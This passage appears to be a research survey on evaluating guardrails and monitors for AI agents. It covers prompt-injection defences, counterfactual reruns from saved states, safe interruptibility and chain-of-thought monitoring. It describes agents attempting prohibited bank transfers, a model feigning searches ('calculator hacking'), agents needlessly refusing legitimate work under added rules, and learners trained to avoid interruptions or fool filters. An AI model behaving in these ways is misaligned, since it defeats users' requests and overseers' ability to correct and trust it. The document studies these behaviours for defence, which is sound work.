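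The agent makes its revised proposal from the same state of the computer, but the agent has now read an objection. The objection may help it find a safe way to do the task, and also gives it some idea of what the guardrail looks for.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 tasks that they had added hazards to. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history the agent should keep. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the guardrail, it again finished 28 safely, but it finished 15 unsafely and the guardrail stopped the other 2.

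Both totals are 28 because one run that had been unsafe became safe and the guardrail halted another that had previously succeeded. The guardrail also halted one run that had been unsafe. Halting the successful run is a failure of transparency, and the 15 unsafe completions are failures of soundness. We can attribute both halts to the guardrail, but it is less clear whether the guardrail made the unsafe run safe, since an agent may act differently each time it repeats a task.

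Other guardrails also take information away from the agent when they block an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines AgentWatcher, a monitor that looks for malicious instructions in the text an agent reads. When AgentWatcher flags an action, the surrounding software cancels it and deletes earlier tool results from the agent's history, so the agent continues with less information. On 200 test inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but the agent's task completion rate fell from 60% to 28%. An agent's behavior after a block therefore reflects the guardrail's design as well as the agent's own tendencies.

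### What agents did after AttriGuard blocked them

Ahad and colleagues also studied AttriGuard, which defends agents against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent will read. In their running example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent has to look up her account number. The user chose the recipient, even though the account number comes from an outside source. An attacker could use the same source to instruct the agent to pay Mallory instead.

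Some guardrails try to detect such attacks by measuring how strongly outside text influenced an action. Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 cases in which they moved one necessary value, such as the account number, from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same. A score of this kind moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, with both language models they used to compute it. On average, it moved further than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A guardrail that relied on this score would block some legitimate payments, and engineers who counted every block as an averted attack would count those payments too.

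AttriGuard works differently, but its blocks are also hard to interpret. It runs its own counterfactual, testing whether the agent would still propose the same action if outside text had less control over the agent. If the proposed action exactly matches the one in this counterfactual, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise, the action may go to a further review. In repeated tests on the 24 cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a block in these tests was clearly not good evidence that the action was unauthorised.

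Those tests ended with the verdict, so Ahad and colleagues ran agents to completion on 14 other tasks to find out what happened next. The outside text either contained nothing relevant, agreed with the user's request or conflicted with it. They ran each task in each of these three conditions five times with AttriGuard on and five times with it off, for a total of 420 runs. They recorded whether a particular unauthorised outcome occurred and whether the outcome the user had authorised occurred.

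| Outside text | AttriGuard | Unauthorised outcome | Authorised outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Off | 0 of 70 | 41 of 70 |
| Nothing relevant | On | 0 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | Off | 0 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | On | 0 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | Off | 17 of 70 | 38 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | On | 2 of 70 | 47 of 70 |

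With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 24.3% to 2.9% of runs. The best estimate is that AttriGuard prevented 15 unauthorised outcomes in 70 runs. The 95% interval is wide, from 3 to 30, because there were only 14 tasks and the five runs of each task are not independent.

AttriGuard's effect on authorised outcomes is less certain. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce them more when the text conflicted with the user's request than when it agreed. Instead, authorised outcomes fell by 8 with agreeing text and rose by 9 with conflicting text. The 95% interval for that rise runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 39, so AttriGuard may not have helped users get what they asked for even under attack.

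Ahad and colleagues then traced the runs with conflicting text in which AttriGuard had blocked an important proposal. It blocked 13 proposals that would have produced the unauthorised outcome, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and none of those 9 runs ended with the authorised outcome.

The 9 losses are easier to attribute to the blocks than the 12 recoveries. In the losses, the agent had proposed the right action, and carrying it out would very probably have produced the authorised outcome. The recoveries are less clear because, without the block, the agent might have obeyed the attacker's text and still completed the user's request later in the same run.

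The agent may also have been equally persistent after correct and wrong blocks, so these results don't establish that agents recover from correct blocks and give up after wrong ones. With five runs per task, the 9 wrong blocks could have come from as few as two tasks, and AttriGuard may have rejected every reasonable way to proceed in those tasks.

The first block in a run shows more about how an agent would behave without a guardrail than later blocks do. If the agent doesn't know about the guardrail, and the guardrail changes nothing until it first blocks an action, then everything the agent does up to and including proposing that action is what it would have done without the guardrail. The log therefore shows what the agent would have attempted, but not what would have happened next. Counting later blocked proposals as further evidence of unguarded behaviour would include retries that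 the agent made only because of the first block.

### Attempts and completed violations

A guardrail can log an attempt even when it prevents the result, so counting attempts might make up for the missing outcomes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared attempts with completed violations in a simulated bank that limited the size of transfers. The study tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in words. In the second, it could make transfers, but the software blocked prohibited ones. In the third, the software let prohibited transfers through and recorded them.

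A model's statements are a poor substitute for observing what it would have done without the guardrail. In the arm without tools, Llama never endorsed a violation, whatever the prompt, but when it could make transfers, it broke the rules or tried to in 63% of runs with ordinary prompts.

The comparison between the two arms with tools is harder to interpret. On prompts that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked violations, and completed one in 41% when the software allowed them. Yu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that blocked and failed actions can conceal many attempts, so measuring outcomes alone underestimates the risk. Their conclusion is right, and the blocking arm alone supports it. No prohibited transfer could go through in that arm, so a record of outcomes would show no violations, even though Llama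 attempted one in 82% of cases.

To estimate how many harms blocking prevented, we would subtract completed violations with blocking from completed violations without it. If blocking always works, that is 41 − 0 = 41 per 100 cases. The gap between attempts and completed violations is also 41 (82 − 41), but this is a coincidence, and the gap does not measure the harms prevented. If 60% of cases had ended in a completed violation when the software allowed it, blocking would have prevented 60 violations per 100 cases, while the gap would have shrunk to 82 − 60 = 22.

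Even the estimate of 41 depends on the two arms, which are separate runs, being alike except for the blocking. Yu and colleagues say that the model received identical observations in both arms and that they turned off random sampling, which should make the model's first action the same in each. Yet in their printed example of the two arms, the model's first transfer request differs, although the prompt is the same. Something other than the response to that request must therefore have varied, perhaps the description of the tools or some small instability in the computation. If first requests differ before anything is blocked, blocking isn't the only cause of the difference between the arms.

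The gap between the two published percentages may also be an artifact of the denominator. Yu and colleagues describe 50 prompts of each kind in each arm but give a sample of 100 for this comparison, and they also report 82% as the rate of attempted and completed violations across the two arms with tools. Suppose Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs with blocking and completed one in 41 of the 50 runs without it. The combined rate would be 82 of 100, and completed violations alone would be 41 of the same 100. Both published percentages would then be correct, but the rate in each arm would be 82%, with no gap to explain. This reading is plausible because one percentage is exactly twice the other, but that doesn't prove it.

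If the gap is real, counting every case with a blocked attempt in a guardrail's log as one prevented harm would give twice the true number, because only half as many cases would end in a violation without blocking as contain an attempt with it. An attempt can fail even when nothing blocks it, for example because the agent fills in a form incorrectly or gives up halfway.

A better experiment would record the agent's first request before the guardrail acts on it. It would then either block or allow the request at random, much as Stripe released some payments at random, or restore the run to that point and continue it twice, once with the request blocked and once with it allowed.

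### Guardrails that only give instructions

Some guardrails never block anything. AgentGuard, which Dai and Wang (2026) built for coding agents, adds rules to the text the agent reads before it acts. Dai and Wang derived 15 rules from 461 records of earlier failures. One forbids weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. The agent keeps all its tools and permissions, so it can ignore the rules.

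A log from such an agent reveals even less about how it would behave without intervention than a log of blocks does. A command that a guardrail refuses still appears in the log, but if the rules work, the agent never proposes the command. Dai and Wang therefore needed runs without the rules. They used 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a file that doesn't exist. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them, always from a fresh copy of the same project.

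| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal action somewhere in the run | 207 of 300 | 80 of 300 |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0 of 300 | 58 of 300 |
| Fully successful run | 65 of 300 | 105 of 300 |

The drop in abnormal runs is large, and the rise in fully successful runs is also unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in completed legitimate work might be. The main drawback is the 58 runs in which the agent needlessly refused or abandoned work. In the older theory's terms, the rules made the agent's behaviour neither sound nor transparent, but most users would probably still prefer the agent with the rules.

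Dai and Wang also compared the two arms task by task. Abnormal behaviour occurred only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, in both arms in 33 and in neither in 23. Some tasks would differ between the arms even if the rules did nothing, so the rules may not have fixed all 41 tasks or spoiled all 3. Suppose that every run has a 30% chance of going wrong in either arm, and that a task counts as abnormal if any of its three runs goes wrong. The chance that a task is abnormal in a given arm is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance that it is abnormal only without the rules is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 22%. It is equally likely to be abnormal only with them. The imbalance of 41 to 3 is therefore strong evidence that the rules helped on average, but it doesn't show which tasks they helped.

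Three reviewers judged how the rules affected each of the 300 runs that had them. They found that the rules improved safety in 129 runs, 29 of which also lost some legitimate work. They found no effect in 139 runs and harm in 32. Of the harmed runs, 25 only lost legitimate work, 6 only became less safe, and 1 did both.

The reviewers could judge each run only by comparing it with separate runs of the same task. Their totals are consistent with the measured difference. They found that safety improved in 129 runs and worsened in 7, a net gain of 122, and the number of abnormal runs fell by 127. This check is limited because the same reviewers decided which runs were abnormal. They could also tell which runs had the rules, since the added text appeared in the records. Although they agreed closely with one another, all three could have judged the runs with AgentGuard more favorably. The effect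 seems too large for that bias to explain all of it, but precise figures such as 129 deserve some caution.

A monitor can also intervene by questioning an agent. In *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents in both arms expected live questions, and asking the questions cut the completion rate for unwanted side tasks from 46.0% to 20.7%.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

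In all of these experiments, the agent's response to a guardrail lasted only as long as the run. Earlier reinforcement learning research examined agents that keep learning while being interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) were concerned that an agent expecting a reward for finishing a task might learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its off switch. They called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't lead it to prevent or seek them. Such an agent learns how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions, so if the interruptions stop, it should behave as well as one that was never interrupted.

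They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa can easily be modified to have it. A small example shows why the two differ. A delivery robot at a junction can take the long way round for a reward of 6, or take a corridor to a door, where continuing earns 10 and stopping earns 0. A supervisor at the door makes the robot stop in half of the runs.

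Both algorithms learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and move that value towards a target after every step. The reward for the step is r, the next state is s′ and the next action is a′.

Q-learning target: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions

Sarsa target: r + Q(s′, a′) for the next action that takes effect

At the door, both algorithms learn that continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning gives the corridor that leads there the value of the best action at the door, which is 10, however often the supervisor steps in. Sarsa averages over what happens at the door, so it gives the corridor a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The table leaves out the small effect of the random moves both algorithms make to explore.

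| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the corridor | 10 | 5 |
| Value of the long way | 6 | 6 |
| Route the robot learns | Corridor | Long way |
| Average reward with the supervisor | 5 | 6 |
| Reward once the supervisor has gone | 10 | 6 |

Sarsa earns more reward while the supervisor is there because it has learned to stay away from the door. A designer can make it safely interruptible by changing its update target to use the action the robot's own policy would have chosen at the door instead of the one the supervisor imposed. This change brings the corridor's value back to 10.

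If the supervisor is removed, the Sarsa robot still takes the long way. An observer might conclude that the robot prefers that route, but it learned to go that way only because of past interruptions. A robot trained without the supervisor would use the corridor.

Q-learning is unaffected by the supervisor only if it credits each reward to the action that took effect. Suppose the robot doesn't detect the override and credits the result to its own choice to continue. Continuing then earns 10 half of the time and 0 the other half, so the values of continuing and of the corridor both fall to 5. The Q-learning robot now takes the long way too.

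Langlois and Everitt generalised this work from interruptions to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. Their 2021 proofs showed that the effect of overrides depends on the training algorithm. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent trained behind a learned filter came to produce inputs that the filter misjudged. Other researchers have extended safe interruptibility to several agents learning at the same time.

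These results mostly matter little for today's language-model agents, which don't usually update their weights while they work, unless developers use guarded runs as training data. Reinforcement learning for language models generally searches directly for behaviour that earns a high reward, so it is closer to the methods that respond to overrides than to Q-learning. If a block lowers the reward for a run, training will favour whatever avoids blocks, which could be following the rules or breaking them in ways the guardrail doesn't detect.

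## Rerunning an AI system from a saved point

Unlike a bail defendant or a patient, an AI agent can be rerun from an earlier point. An engineer can restore the agent and the computer it works on to the moment before a guardrail blocked an action, let the action through, and watch what happens next.

The rerun may also end differently because the restored copy lacks something the original had, or because language models generate text partly at random. How much the rerun can show therefore depends on its null control, a rerun with nothing changed.

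### Checking the restored copy

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that an obvious null control, comparing restored copies with each other, can miss a serious fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a simulated environment in which an agent's tools fail at random, and replaced the agent with a fixed script to exclude a language model's randomness. They saved 24 states partway through tasks and restored five exact copies of each. The five copies behaved identically to each other in all 24 states, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

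The fault came from the random numbers. A program draws these in order from a long sequence set by a starting value called the seed. If the original run has used 40 numbers before the save, its next tool call uses the 41st. The saved state did not include this position, so all five copies continued from the same wrong place in the sequence, and their tools failed at the same wrong moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every restored run matched the original.

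The control therefore has to compare an unaltered rerun with the original run, not just reruns with one another, and it has to compare more than the final result. The script retried each failed tool until it worked, so every run received the same final grade, and comparing only the grades would not have shown any difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether a language model would behave differently if its tools failed at other moments, though an agent that reads each result could well do so.

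When a company runs a model on its own servers, outside researchers usually can't repeat a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with identical seeds, and none of four replies matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Four replies is a tiny sample, but researchers who use hosted models need a way to measure this variation. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes one in a study of AI agents that play a social-deduction game. The researchers restored the game at the start of a day, reworded everything one player said and let the day play out again. They also replayed the day twice for each player without rewording, and compared the reworded replays with these unchanged ones.

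Averaging over many reruns reduces the noise, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. If the restored copy always has a slower network connection than the original, a thousand reruns will all include that difference. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) holds that starting two runs from the same frozen state does not by itself prove what caused the difference between them.

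Repeated reruns show how often the agent would succeed from the saved point, while a single exact rerun would show what the original run would have done. That success rate is still much more specific than an average over bail defendants or card payments, because all the reruns share one history up to the change.

### Replacing one action in a failed run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used restored runs to test whether AI models can find the decisive mistake in another model's work. In the simulated back office of an online shop, small language models, called workers, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A program then checks the shop's records to the cent. When a worker has failed, a second model reads the whole run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action for it. Canale and Soulis restore the state before that step, carry out the new action and let the same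 worker continue on its own.

To restore a state, their software repeats every earlier action and confirms that each result matches the original run byte for byte. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for this kind of comparison with the original run. The simulated office has no randomness of its own, so only the worker's behavior can vary after the restored point.

The worker might have succeeded on a second try without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore let it continue k = 5 times after the new action and another 5 times after its own original action, repeated at the same step. They call the second set a paired placebo, and it serves as the null control. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

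causal repair = (successes after the new action) / k − (successes after the original action) / k

In one 44-step run, the worker failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows four of the corrections that models proposed.

| Proposed correction | Success after the correction | Success after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
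| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Without the placebo, the changed refund in the last row would have scored 0, which would have hidden the fact that it made success less likely. When rerun from step 42 with its original refund, the worker often succeeded, presumably because it wrote the email afresh. When rerun from one step later, with the faulty email already sent, it succeeded only once in five. The placebo therefore has to start from the same step as the correction.

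Across the 62 failed runs in the test, workers that restarted at a random step with their original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. So a model that picked steps at random and changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Subtracting the placebo brought its score to −0.6 points, which is zero apart from noise.

xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which model chooses best, but it is good evidence that a single well-chosen action can rescue about half of these failures.

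Causal repair measures the effect of swapping one action for another. It doesn't measure the effect of a refusal, because the worker sees only the result of the new action, whereas agents behind a guardrail can read a refusal and respond to it. A successful repair also doesn't show where the problem began. If a worker skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the document or correcting the refund may lead to success.

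### Runs with uncertain outcomes

Before scoring, Canale and Soulis filtered 143 candidate runs by repeating the worker's own action five times at each run's first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email. They kept a failed run only if at most one of the five reruns succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. This left 103 runs to score, 62 of the 78 failures and 41 of the 65 successes.

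There is a practical reason for this. If a worker would succeed half of the time anyway, a correction can raise its success rate by at most 50 percentage points, and an estimate of that 50% from five reruns has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 points. A benchmark of such runs would need far more reruns to detect a correction's effect.

But the selection also removes the runs where the counterfactual is least certain, which are the ones where a monitor's log leaves the most doubt. Canale and Soulis had already limited the candidates to tasks that the worker failed in at least two of three attempts. Of 124 clean failures at first attempt, 62 reached the final test. The score of +51.3 points therefore applies to failures that were almost certain to happen again. It doesn't show how much a correction would help an agent that had an even chance of recovering unaided.

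The filter also probably let a few uncertain runs through, because a run with an even chance of success will succeed at most once in five restarts about 19% of the time. And it tests each run at only one point. The 62 failures had an average success rate of 3.5% when workers restarted from the first irreversible step, against 27.7% from a random step, probably because many random steps come earlier, when the worker is still gathering information and can gather it differently.

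Excluding failures that don't repeat may matter more as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only 3 consistent failures in 210 first attempts. When they reran these, the worker recovered 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none qualified. If capable agents fail mostly by chance, this exclusion will remove most of their failures.

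Researchers can avoid this kind of exclusion by choosing at random which decisions to rerun. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this while training agents that answer questions by searching through documents. For each decision, a program predicts the decision's credit d, meaning how much better the final score will be than if the agent had done something else. The researchers then rerun some decisions, each with a known probability q. A rerun restores the same state twice, tries the agent's action and an alternative, and gives an observed difference D. The corrected credit is

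d + (S / q) × (D − d),

where S is 1 if they reran the decision and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose d is 0.1, q is 0.2 and the true average difference is 0.3. Four-fifths of the time, the estimate stays at 0.1. The remaining fifth of the time, it adds five times the observed error, which averages 5 × 0.2 = 1. The overall average is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, which equals the true average difference. Stripe weighted its released payments the same way, but this method also adds a prediction to reduce the noise. On 2,000 decisions for which Meng and colleagues could calculate the exact answer, the correction lowered the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

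### Diagnosis and live supervision

The models in the main test had the complete run and the information that it had failed. A monitor has neither, so Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. A supervisor followed a recorded run step by step and saw each irreversible action before it took effect. It could replace only one action per run, and the worker continued from that point. This test used the same 62 failed runs, mixed with 25 successful ones.

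OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosis, with a causal repair of +45.2 points, but as a live supervisor on the same failures it scored only +30.6. The gap, calculated from unrounded scores, is 14.5 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23. The live supervisor's smaller choice of steps explains little of this gap, because 90% of the model's diagnoses named steps where it could also have intervened live.

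GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in too early. In 40% of the failed runs, it acted before the step it had named in its diagnosis. 81% of its live corrections made the worker read something, compared with 41 to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake. Three other models took both tests, and none showed a clear gap between the two results, so this may be a weakness of one model. It is still a reason to test a monitor on live decisions and not on how well it explains failures afterwards.

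Needless interventions did almost no harm in this test, changing the average success rate on the 25 successful runs by less than one point. The selection of runs may also have contributed to this result, since all 25 were chosen from runs that succeeded in at least four of five restarts. This filter removed most of the runs that only just succeed, which would be easier to spoil.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

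Researchers at OpenAI used saved points on a much larger scale, changing the model instead of one action. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as misstating what a tool returned or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of replies in each category was used to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in that way after release. Because the openings come from real conversations, the model rarely classifies them as tests.

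After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. Across 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and actual rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the categories differ so much in frequency. In real use of GPT-5.4, they ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 cases per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that roughly separates common from rare misbehaviour will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the preceding model in the study.

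Williams and colleagues also used that assumption as the baseline for their main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate. It was not (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error, by the preregistered measure, was no smaller. The researchers had revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and they later corrected some errors in the analysis. The hypothesis failed with the original forecasts, the revised forecasts and the corrected figures.

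The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Across three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

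Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no violations by either model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7. Nobody can know before a release which categories will change, and over all 27 comparisons the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16. The simulation therefore looks useful for warning of changes, which a developer needs more than confirmation that little has changed, but its advantage is smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

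### The simulator's own error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, about a third of the actual rate.

A miss like this can have two causes. People may have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, whose conversations supplied the openings, or the simulator may not have reproduced GPT-5.4's real working conditions. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a null control for the whole procedure, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies to openings from its own traffic after release. The model, the source of the conversations and the graders are then the same as in real use. If the simulated rate still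 differs from the real one by more than chance, the simulator is responsible.

The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on own traffic) × (rate on own traffic / real rate)

The first factor on the right is the effect of using another model's traffic, and the second is the simulator's error. Suppose the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000, the simulator gives 10 on the model's own traffic, and the real rate is 40. Using the other model's traffic doubled the figure and the simulator's error cut it to a quarter, so the forecast is half the real rate. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a forecast can look more accurate than the simulator that produced it.

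With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulator must therefore account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8, of the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software generated replies differently from the live service. They have since changed this. Their explanation seems plausible, because calculator hacking depends on how a tool works.

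An experiment with old conversations also suggests that the source of the openings matters less than one might expect. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

A model has no traffic of its own until it is released, so before then developers can run this null control only on an older model. That would reveal simulator faults that affect both models, but it might miss a fault that affects a behaviour only the new model shows.

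Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave that model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; random guessing would give 50%.

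This is encouraging, though a judge can mistake a simulation for real use even when it gets the rate of some rare behaviour wrong. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own coding work tests the accuracy of the rates more directly, and OpenAI describes the resulting rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

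### Replaying a log or letting the system act again

The deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. Everything before it comes from a fixed log, including the older model's replies and the user's responses to them. GPT-5.4 would have written different replies, and users would have answered differently. In ReplayRCA, by contrast, the worker makes all its own decisions after the change. This difference matters most when a system learns from the data it collects, because results based on a fixed log can then be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

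Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves this for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two levers and adjusts its preference after each reward. One way to measure how much an early reward affected the learner's final preference is to remove the reward's effect and put the learner through the same later choices and rewards as before, which Rege calls replay. The other is to intervene by removing the effect and letting the learner make its later choices again. Rege shows that the two measurements can have opposite signs.

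A version of the example in the proof needs only two rounds. Let p be the learner's probability of choosing lever A. The learner stores its preference as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It adds s/p to this value if A gives a reward and subtracts s/(1 − p) if B does, where s is a step size. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to rewards from a lever the learner was unlikely to choose.

Suppose that both levers always pay and that p starts at 1/4. In the first round, the learner happens to choose A. With s = (ln 3)/4, the reward raises p to 1/2. If the learner had ignored the reward, p would have stayed at 1/4. In the second round, s is 1.5, which gives these final probabilities of choosing A:

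| | Learner counts the first reward | Learner ignores the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice is A | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Second choice is B | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Average under replay | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Average when the learner chooses again | 50.0% | 28.1% |

The first reward, given for choosing A, raised the learner's final preference for A, but replay makes it seem to have lowered it. Replay uses the second choices that the original learner would have made, half of them A and half B, and with those choices, ignoring the first reward raises the final preference for A by 1.8 points. A learner that had ignored the reward would have chosen A only a quarter of the time in the second round. When it makes that choice itself, its final preference for A averages 28.1%, so the first reward raised the preference by about 22 points. In Rege's proof, the reward's influence is reduced very slightly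 instead of removed, and B is rewarded slightly less often than A, but the reversal works in the same way.

In this example, a fixed log is enough to correct the error, because the learner affects the data only through its choice of lever and the probabilities of both choices are known. We can count each case with A as half a case (0.25 / 0.5) and each case with B as one and a half cases (0.75 / 0.5), which gives 28.1% again. Rege proves that this kind of correction works in general if the learner affects later data only through its own choices and the original learner had some chance of making every choice that the altered one would make.

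Rerunning from a saved point fails if the environment responds to the learner in unknown ways, as users or attackers might. Rege constructs environments that give identical results in every possible replay but respond differently to a real intervention, so replaying cannot tell them apart. The difference is small when each update is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of either choice.

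The same mistake is easy to make with an agent trained behind a guardrail. An engineer who wants to know what the agent would be like without the guardrail might delete the blocked runs from the training log and retrain on the rest, but those remaining runs came from an agent that had already learned from earlier blocks. The engineer would have to return to a copy saved before the guardrail was introduced and let it generate new runs with the guardrail off, in a simulated environment if those runs could do harm.

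## Planted hints used to score monitors

A monitor in everyday use usually has only one run to examine, with no rerun for comparison. It would be much more informative if it could distinguish, from that run alone, behaviour caused by an outside influence from behaviour that would have occurred anyway. Researchers test whether monitors can do this by planting an influence, which stands in for a monitor's intervention. They count behaviour as induced if it would not have occurred without the planted influence.

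### The same question with and without a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and another model can read it as a monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well such monitors work. In their simplest test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times, both with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor has indicated answer D. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and decides whether the hint influenced the answer.

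For each run, X is 1 if the prompt contained the hint, and Y is 1 if the model gave the target answer, the one the hint points to. Z is 1 if the monitor flagged the run as influenced by the hint. Guan and colleagues tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even though the control runs did not, so the monitor has to judge from what the model wrote.

The total effect of the hint is the difference between the two arms:

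TE = P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)

Dividing by the rate in the hinted arm gives the smallest share of hinted target answers that the hint can have caused:

R = TE / P(Y=1 | X=1)

Suppose the model answers 100 times in each arm and gives the target answer 70 times with the hint and 40 times without it. Then TE is 0.30 and R is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. The hint caused at least 30 of the 70 target answers, but no record says which 30. Guan and colleagues therefore require only that the monitor flag a large enough share of them:

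score = min(P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1)

A monitor that flags 15 of the 70 scores 0.5, and one that flags 30 or more scores 1. Because a monitor could get 1 by flagging everything, Guan and colleagues multiply this score by √(a × b), where a is the share of runs without the hint that the monitor leaves unflagged, and b is the share it leaves unflagged among hinted runs that ended in some other answer. A monitor that flags every run therefore scores 0.

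The penalty doesn't catch a monitor that flags target answers the model would have given without the hint. A monitor that flags all 70 hinted target answers and nothing else gets a perfect score, even though as many as 40 of those answers would have occurred anyway. Guan and colleagues recognise this weakness and wrote extra cases by hand in which the model mentions the hint but gives the target answer for other reasons. Their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, rarely flagged those cases. This is reassuring, but handwritten reasons are probably clearer than the ones models give in real runs.

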